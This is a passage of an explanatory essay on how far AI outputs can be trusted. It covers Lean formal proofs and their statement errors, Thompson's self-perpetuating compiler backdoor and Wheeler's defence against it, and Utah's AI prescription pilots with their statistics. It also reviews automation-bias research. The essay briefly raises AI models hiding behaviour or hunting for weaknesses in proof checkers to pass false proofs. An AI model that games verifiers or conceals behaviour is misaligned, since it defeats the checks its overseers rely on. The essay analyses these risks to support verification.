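In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is at least 3, then x^k + y^k does not equal z^k. This looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, so Lean will reject every attempt to prove it. Its negation, however, will pass:

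`theorem fermat_is_false : ¬ ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k`

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive numbers. If a formal version of it also allows zero, the values 0, 0 and 0 with the exponent 3 disprove that version in a line of arithmetic. The proof's author could announce a computer-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and every step would be valid, even though the proof doesn't apply to the actual theorem.

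A mistake can also make a hard theorem easy. Suppose somebody corrects the statement by requiring x, y and z to be positive but accidentally adds the condition that z is less than x. Lean will accept a very short proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem", because x^k alone is larger than z^k.

Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice these mistakes, because the statement fits on one line. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. For the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem, the crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. He has met nobody who claims to have checked all the most important definitions. In his view, the strongest evidence that this statement is correct is that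 a system proved it. A proof is good evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem false, such as a group missing from the list, but not against one that makes it too easy to prove.

Sometimes the theorem proved in Lean differs from the one stated in the paper. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that had Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain computations must be. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Anthropic discloses in its paper that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean cannot check whether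 the two match, so a reader who relies on that comparison is trusting the models again.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a correct formal proof may not match the argument in the accompanying paper. They examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, this difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse part of it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, though an expert can still check a particular statement.

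Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator that reduces the reader's work to this task. The reader, or somebody she trusts, writes the statement in a separate file and lists the axioms she allows. According to Lean's reference manual, comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox so that malicious code cannot interfere with the rest of the computer. It then replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem matches the statement in her file.

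### Thompson's compiler

All of this assumes that the checking program does what its source code specifies. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, questioned that assumption in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described a fault that no one could find by reading source code.

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary file that a computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one.

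Thompson began with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such programs exist, and they can contain and reproduce any amount of extra material.

He then showed that a compiler can retain something that is no longer in its source. Suppose the developers of a C compiler want it to recognise \v, the code for a character called the vertical tab. The old compiler doesn't recognise \v, so they write the character's number, 11, in the source and compile it. The new compiler recognises \v, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the binary of the compiler that built it.

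Thompson's attack combines the two ideas. He altered the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into the system. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was translating a compiler and inserted both alterations into the result. After compiling this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source. The source code of both programs was now clean, but each new compiler would still contain the alterations, and each new login program would still accept his password.

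Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. The same attack could work on Lean. A tampered compiler could produce a kernel that accepted any proof containing a certain hidden mark, even if the kernel's source was perfect. (A trained model can hide behaviour too, and it has no readable source to begin with.)

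This is a good objection to the idea that a computer check removes all need for trust, but a weaker argument that the reader must trust Anthropic or OpenAI. The people who could plant Thompson's fault supply Lean, the compiler and the computer, and they had no part in writing the proof. To do so, an AI developer would have to tamper with their software or persuade the reader to use its own.

### Wheeler's reply

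The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed in his 2009 doctoral dissertation how to detect Thompson's fault using a second compiler. Suppose we have the source and binary of compiler A and suspect that the binary contains code that isn't in the source. We also have compiler T, written by different people.

1. Use T to compile A's source. The result, X, should behave as A's source says, although its binary will look different from A's because T translates in its own way.
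2. Use X to compile A's source again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the original binary of A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with and compiled itself in the same way, X and A perform the same translation, so Y and A will be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, its binary includes instructions that don't come from the source. Y will lack those instructions, so Y and A will differ.

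Compiler T can be flawed or even malicious. The method fails only if T reproduces the same alterations when it compiles A's source, which is unlikely if the two compilers have separate histories. The compilation must also give the same result every time. A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source to see whether it is any good.

Independent proof checkers apply the same idea to Lean. One of them, nanoda, is written in the programming language Rust. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another, written in Lean itself. It helps catch mistakes in the original kernel but protects less against a tampered Lean compiler, since both would depend on it. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, passed two independent checkers.

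Two checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident, but their agreement is weaker evidence when the proof comes from someone who has studied them both. Nanoda did not have the fault that Kumar exploited in July 2026, but it had a different one, and he showed that a single false proof could exploit both faults. A reader who suspects that a model is looking for weaknesses in checkers should want to use several, all up to date.

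### Which outputs are cheap to check

Some answers, such as proofs, are hard to find but easy to check. Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group of 300. But if an AI system supplies 300 names, a short program can confirm the answer by looking up all 44,850 pairs, even if the system usually lies. If the system instead replied that no such group exists, the program would have no names to check.

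Computer code is fairly easy to check because a programmer can run it on examples with known results. Sourced claims are too, if the reader can access the sources. She has to confirm that a source exists, which takes seconds, and that it supports the claim, which may take an hour. Neither step would reveal contrary evidence that the answer left out.

A diagnosis is harder to check than a proof. A laboratory test may settle it, but often the only check is to wait and see how the illness develops, and treatment changes that course. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made. Even afterwards, one dry afternoon does not refute a 70% chance of rain, so forecasters are better judged on many forecasts than on one. Advice is harder still to check, because someone who takes a job on a chatbot's recommendation will learn how that job turns out but never how the alternative would have gone. For outputs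 like these, a user needs other evidence, such as how often similar answers have been right.

### When a partial check misleads

A check can be sound and still cover less than the person relying on it thinks. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant for a function that finds a customer's record by name. She tests it with a customer who exists and one who doesn't, and both tests pass. The tests are accurate, but they cover only ordinary use. The function pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command, so an attacker can type part of a command instead of a name and receive every record in the database.

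Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched professional developers write security-sensitive code with an AI assistant. They recruited 15 people, and none who took part in the coding sessions mentioned security in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in an interview. The assistant tended to produce code that worked but lacked protections nobody had asked for. Some developers had a habit of asking, once the code worked, whether any security problems remained, and this helped when they remembered. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and the sessions used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. But the study does show that developers can know about a danger and still accept code after testing only whether it works.

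Formal proof can mislead in the same way when it covers only part of a program. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from CE Labs, which uses formal verification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) quotes CE Labs as replying that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Even if that is true, a customer who took "verified" to describe the whole library was still exposed, because an attacker can also use a flaw in the unverified part.

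## Utah's AI prescriber and what a track record supports

A patient with acne can ask how often the AI system that wrote her prescription has been right for other people, though she can't check the prescription itself the way a reader can check a proof.

Since October 5, 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get acne prescriptions without seeing a doctor by using Nolla Derm, an AI app made by Nolla Health. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*).

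The AI chooses from a short list of preapproved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These limits come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also set out how supervision loosens. With the patient numbers that Nolla announced, the stages are:

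1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a reported side effect.

To move to the next stage, the app needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. News reports differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third.

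### Results so far

Nolla has said that the first stage will last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before December 28, 2026. As of early December, neither the company nor the state appears to have published results from the pilot. The state's permission doesn't substitute for those results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) forbids the company to imply in its advertising that Utah endorses the product.

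Nolla does have figures from before the launch. It told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, mentions more than 10,000 test cases in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. If the 96% covers 10,000 cases, clinicians disagreed with as many as 400 recommendations. Those disagreements would matter much more if the clinicians suspected skin cancer than if they preferred a slightly different cream.

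More is known about an older Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. At launch, Doctronic reported that its AI agreed with doctors over 99% of the time, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Yesil's *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (2026) reports that in the state's early data, physicians agreed with 91% of recommendations at first and 97% after a second review. The company's figure and the state's may cover different kinds of case, but anyone who had relied on the company's figure would have expected far fewer disagreements.

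After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. But a licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal, so that record reflects the work of both the AI and the practitioners. The same will be true of Nolla's first 100 patients. If a physician stops a bad prescription before it harms a patient, the AI's error appears only in the count of disagreements.

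### What a clean run can rule out

Suppose the app issues 100 prescriptions and none contains a serious error. If each prescription independently has a chance p of a serious error, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. With p at 3%, that is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%, so the result would be surprising. It would not be surprising with p at 1%, because the chance is then about 37%.

By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. For n cases, the highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

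p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3 divided by n when n is large. The table gives the bound for several values of n, and the chance that a system with a given error rate would have an error-free record.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% | 95% |
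| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost 0 | 5% |

The true rate may be far below the bound. The chance that it is below the bound depends on earlier evidence as well as the record, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Doctors have used acne creams for decades, so there was already good reason to believe that these creams rarely do serious harm. In the early months, the short list protects patients much more than the record does.

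A single serious error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7% if it occurs in 100 cases, and to about 0.9% if it occurs in 500. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 after one error, the app would need about 47,000 cases.

The requirement of 95% agreement is also less strict than it looks when few cases are reviewed. A system that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of scoring 95 or better on its first 100 cases.

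Evidence accumulates even more slowly when physicians review only a sample of prescriptions. If they review 10%, it takes 300,000 prescriptions to produce 30,000 reviewed cases, and a mistake that causes no complaint has a 90% chance of going unreviewed.

### Errors that nobody notices

The formula assumes that cases recorded as clean contained no serious errors, but reviewers may have missed some. If they notice only one serious error in five, 100 apparently clean cases put the ceiling on the error rate at about 15% instead of 3%.

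Some errors are hard for any reviewer to notice. Suppose a patient is pregnant but doesn't mention it in the questionnaire. The AI prescribes tretinoin, and a physician who sees only her answers and photographs approves it. The case counts as agreement, even though the app was supposed to exclude pregnant patients. The physicians may also agree too readily, because doctors tend to follow an AI system's advice even when it is wrong. Another patient might develop a rash, cancel her subscription and see a dermatologist who doesn't know about the pilot and so doesn't report the rash to it.

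Each of these failures produces the same record as success. Yesil therefore describes agreement on review as a measure of whether the system followed the protocol, and asks for trials that follow patients forward in time. Utah asks for more than agreement, including reports of serious adverse events within 24 hours, but those reports can cover only events that somebody learns about.

### Patients unlike the earlier ones

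A record also has to come from cases like the ones it is used to predict. Suppose that only 10 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, and that the AI handles all 500 well. The ceiling for the whole group is 0.6%, but for patients with dark skin it is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Errors also cluster, because a system that misreads one photograph of dark skin will probably misread others. The cases are then not independent, so 500 of them can contain much less information than 500 independent trials.

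A change in the pilot's patients could also be deliberate. Fadul told KSL he hopes to offer the app to patients as young as 13. The pilot now excludes everyone under 18, so its record includes no patients that young. The results for adults would be a reason to try a new pilot with younger patients, in which physicians again approve each prescription.

This problem usually appears as a good overall figure with poor results in some groups. The state can check for it by asking for results by age, skin tone and severity, although each group will have fewer cases and therefore a higher ceiling on its possible error rate.

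### Updates

Suppose the app has 500 clean cases and Nolla then replaces the model behind it. The new version has no cases of its own. Some of the old evidence may still apply, but how much depends on how similarly the two versions behave.

Nolla could find out by running the new version on the stored questionnaires and photographs. Where both versions recommend the same treatment, the physicians' earlier judgement still holds. If they differ in 20 of the 500 cases, or 4%, physicians can review those 20. Until they do, the ceiling on the new version's error rate is roughly the old 0.6% plus 4%, because it can go wrong only where the old version did or where the two differ. This assumes that future patients resemble those in the stored cases. It also misses the effect of rewording the app's questions, which might change patients' answers.

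Frequent updates can prevent any version of the model from building a long record. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and Nolla changed the model every month, the ceiling on each version's error rate could not fall below about 0.3%, even if physicians reviewed every case and found no errors. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30 months with the same version. With monthly updates, the patient depends on how Nolla tests each new version, and the company's record of keeping its word may help her judge that testing.

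The first sign that an update has made the app worse might be a jump in disagreements or complaints after its release. The state can only link the jump to the update if the company records which version issued each prescription.

### Gaming the measure

A company that must reach 95% agreement has an incentive to raise the figure, and it can do so without improving the AI. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 140 have clear cases and 60 have borderline ones. Physicians agree with the AI on 98% of the clear cases and 80% of the borderline ones, or about 92.6% overall. If the company has the app refer 40 of the borderline patients to a human, the app meets the requirement because agreement on the remaining 160 rises to about 95.8%.

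This may be good for the patients, who get a doctor's opinion when the case is difficult. The Utah office wants companies to treat such referrals as a success, and says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer of them. The risk here comes from making more, because someone who read only the agreement rate would think the AI had improved. The referral rate, which companies also report to the state, would show the increase.

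The choice of reviewers can also affect the figure. Fadul, who advises Nolla, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. That is a reason for outsiders to recheck some cases, though it doesn't mean he would approve prescriptions without proper scrutiny. Utah plans for auditing firms and academic health organisations to review the decision logs.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

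A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening avoided several of these problems. The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard practice in Sweden, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software gave each scan a risk score, and that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

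Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike on average, so a difference in results is probably due to the method of reading. Utah has no such comparison. If 2% of Nolla's patients develop a bad rash, nobody will know whether the rate would have been lower if dermatologists had prescribed.

The interim analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 with standard reading, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference in detection fell just short of statistical significance at that stage. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

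Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* They had waited to see which women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. These interval cancers reveal many of the errors that reviewers missed, because a tumour that everyone overlooked may later cause symptoms. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without.

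Sensitivity, the share of these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% (338 of 420) with AI support and 73.8% (262 of 355) without it. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the fall in interval cancers. Some of the extra tumours might have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

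This is strong evidence for using the same software in the same way in a similar screening programme. The study tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show that the software could read scans alone. The evidence also comes from an old version, since the women had their scans in 2021 and 2022. Makers tend to update their software during the years a study waits for outcomes.

### Epic's sepsis model

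Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, built a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

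Epic reported in its documents that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard measure, which is the chance that the model rates a patient who will develop sepsis as higher risk than one who won't. Tossing a coin would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63.

At the alert level studied, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. A hospital that had bought the model because of Epic's figures would have expected much better results.

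Part of the explanation is that each side counted different things. The model used information such as orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on about 77,000 Michigan patients. It scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. All three figures are accurate, but the last is the most relevant to early warning, because a warning would help most before a blood culture is ordered.

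The hospitals' patients also changed. In a separate 2021 study, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nobody had altered the model, but it was now scoring people with a disease absent from its training data.

Ross (2022), in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported that Epic had since changed its definition of when sepsis begins and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients. The Michigan results are therefore a poor guide to how the current version performs. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also makes one hospital's record weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

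### Rare, serious and new situations

If Nolla's app completes 500 cases without a serious error, and physicians have looked hard for one, an adult with mild acne will have good reason to use the cream it prescribes. She can accept a ceiling of 0.6% on the rate of serious errors because the likely harm is a rash that goes away when she stops. The same ceiling would be unacceptable if the error were fatal, since it would allow up to six deaths per 1,000 patients. The worse the possible harm, the more cases a record needs, and serious harms are often so rare that no pilot will include enough cases. Even the Swedish trial, with 106,000 women, couldn't settle whether AI support reduces interval cancers, which affected fewer than 2 women in 1,000.

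Utah's original agreement with Doctronic let the AI begin renewing prescriptions without prior review after 250 prescriptions in total. That averages little more than one for each of the 192 drugs covered, and one prescription without an error only rules out error rates above 95%. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications. If none of them contains a serious error, that puts a ceiling of about 1.2% on the group's serious error rate. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

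Adding similar cases to a track record does little to show how a system will handle situations outside it. Fadul sees promise in using AI to treat influenza and urinary tract infections, but a million correct acne prescriptions would not show whether an app can recognise a kidney infection. Ordinary use also reveals little about how the system responds when somebody tries to trick it. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's AI identified potential vulnerabilities at a time when its record with patients contained no serious incidents.

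## Radiologists given wrong AI advice

Utah relies on physicians to catch the AI prescriber's mistakes, at least for its first patients. This protects patients only if physicians reject the wrong recommendations they see.

In an experiment published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave every scan a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

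| Radiologists' experience | Scans graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced graded fewer than half of the scans correctly. Suggestions that graded a scan too high biased the least experienced radiologists most. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the most experienced.

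Psychologists call this tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. The same review points out that Dratsch and colleagues simulated their AI system, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice. The simulated system was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is more often than a hospital would want from a real product. Because every scan came with a suggestion, the results don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

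### A commercial tool

A pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026, compared mammogram readers' performance with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers first examined scans unaided, then six weeks later used a commercially available AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because the readers would have found more of these cancers without the tool.

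Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these scans slightly less closely with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so it probably doesn't fully explain that fall.

Wrong marks did less damage than missing ones. When the tool marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% unaided. Readers can examine a mark and reject it, but they have no particular place to look on an unmarked scan. Chen's team therefore advises manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers.

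The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, far more often than it would be in a hospital, so the study can't show how many cancers radiologists miss in practice because of automation bias. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers overall, though they may still have missed some that they would have found without it.

Experience protected readers better in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries). When the AI wrongly reported one, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

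### Wrong answers from chatbots

Unlike radiologists, most people who consult a chatbot don't have years of training in the task it advises them on. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

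In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

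Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps reasoning about the problem. The results are clearer evidence that people accepted wrong answers than that they stopped thinking. Someone who thought about the puzzle, settled on 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would be counted as having followed it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it understates the effect of consulting the chatbot because it includes puzzles on which people didn't consult it.

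In the third experiment, money and feedback helped participants override wrong answers. Some earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, while the others overrode 20.0%.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people answer at all. They asked about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because their chatbot nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong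 one raised accuracy with AI to 17%, but people without AI reached 33% with the same incentives.

Past experience may have justified the participants' trust in the chatbot, even though that trust was misplaced here. They had no way to check its answers, and someone who has often received correct answers about films has reason to expect another. Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that failed on these questions, while stronger models frequently answered most of them correctly.

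People can learn from an AI system's mistakes if somebody points them out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that was nearly always right, right half the time or nearly always wrong, depending on their group. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they relied on helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants could judge an assistant by its track record but not by its arguments. Outside a laboratory, people often never learn whether the advice they received was right, so they have no track record to judge by.

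### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with machines, distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. For a radiologist, clearing a scan because the AI failed to mark a tumour is misuse, and ignoring a correct mark is disuse. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decisions, counts both as inappropriate reliance.

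John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust should match what a system can do. On this view, a hospital should want its radiologists to rely on the AI for the kinds of scan it reads well and be more sceptical about the others, rather than simply trust it more.

Research on whether people tend towards misuse or disuse seems contradictory. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if the algorithm had been more accurate. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

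Both findings can be true if people expect algorithms to perform well and then lose trust when they see errors. The experiments by Jones and colleagues partly support this explanation. Reliance on the assistants started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. Participants also relied on AI advisers 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The explanation is incomplete, however, because a radiologist who never learns which tumours she missed doesn't see the errors that would reduce her trust.

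### Measuring appropriate reliance

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that distinguish good use of AI advice from misuse, which a count of how often people follow the advice does not do. Both require people to answer alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer.

- Relative AI reliance is how often people who start wrong switch to correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people who start right resist wrong advice.

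Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans. Alone she gets 60 right, and the AI gets 80 right.

| | AI right (80 scans) | AI wrong (20 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| She starts right | 48 scans, and she keeps her answer on all of them | 12 scans, and she holds firm on 3 |
| She starts wrong | 32 scans, and she switches to the right answer on 24 | 8 scans, and she stays wrong on all of them |

Her relative AI reliance is 24 out of 32, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 3 out of 12, or 25%. She finishes with 48 + 24 + 3 = 75 correct answers. The AI's advice has raised her score by 15, but she would have scored 80 by copying it every time and 92 by using it perfectly. If she still switched on 24 of the 32 scans, she would have to keep her own answer on at least 9 of the 12 to do better than the AI alone.

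This doesn't mean the hospital should remove the radiologist. The two measures count every error equally, and the three mistakes she catches might be the ones that would have killed someone. The measures also can't be calculated for the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because those radiologists saw the suggestions before giving any answer of their own.

### Explanations, sources and delays

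*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer's measures to test whether having the AI explain its advice reduces misuse. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only listed the important features. But people who got examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than when they got no explanation.

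For the radiologist with 100 scans, such an explanation might raise the number of times she correctly switches to the AI's answer from 24 to 28, but reduce the number of the AI's errors she catches from 3 to 1. Her total of correct readings would rise from 75 to 77, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would think that the explanations had made her a better check on the AI.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance in experiments and have sometimes made it worse. A fluent defence of a wrong diagnosis only gives the reader another reason to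 accept it, but an explanation can help if it gives her something she can check, as a proof does.

According to research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but citations can also increase trust when they barely support the answer. Much depends on whether people open the sources. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more tended to use the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If this is typical, sources give the least help to the people most at risk of overreliance.

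Dratsch suggested other remedies to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America. An AI system could show the probability of each output, and hospitals could teach radiologists how it reasons and make sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. A stated probability helps only if it is accurate. If the suggestions that a system labels as 90% certain are right only 70% of the time, the label will encourage misuse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that, in experiments with language models, expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on an answer.

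Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts quick acceptance of AI advice, for example by making people wait for the advice or commit to an answer before they see it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* concludes that cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. Radiologists with a long queue of scans might not want the extra work.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only about 6% of the time, roughly 12 percentage points less often than people without a time limit. A delay might therefore help, but it is unlikely to be enough, since most people without a time limit also accepted the chatbot's mistakes.

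### Trust in AI and trust in its makers

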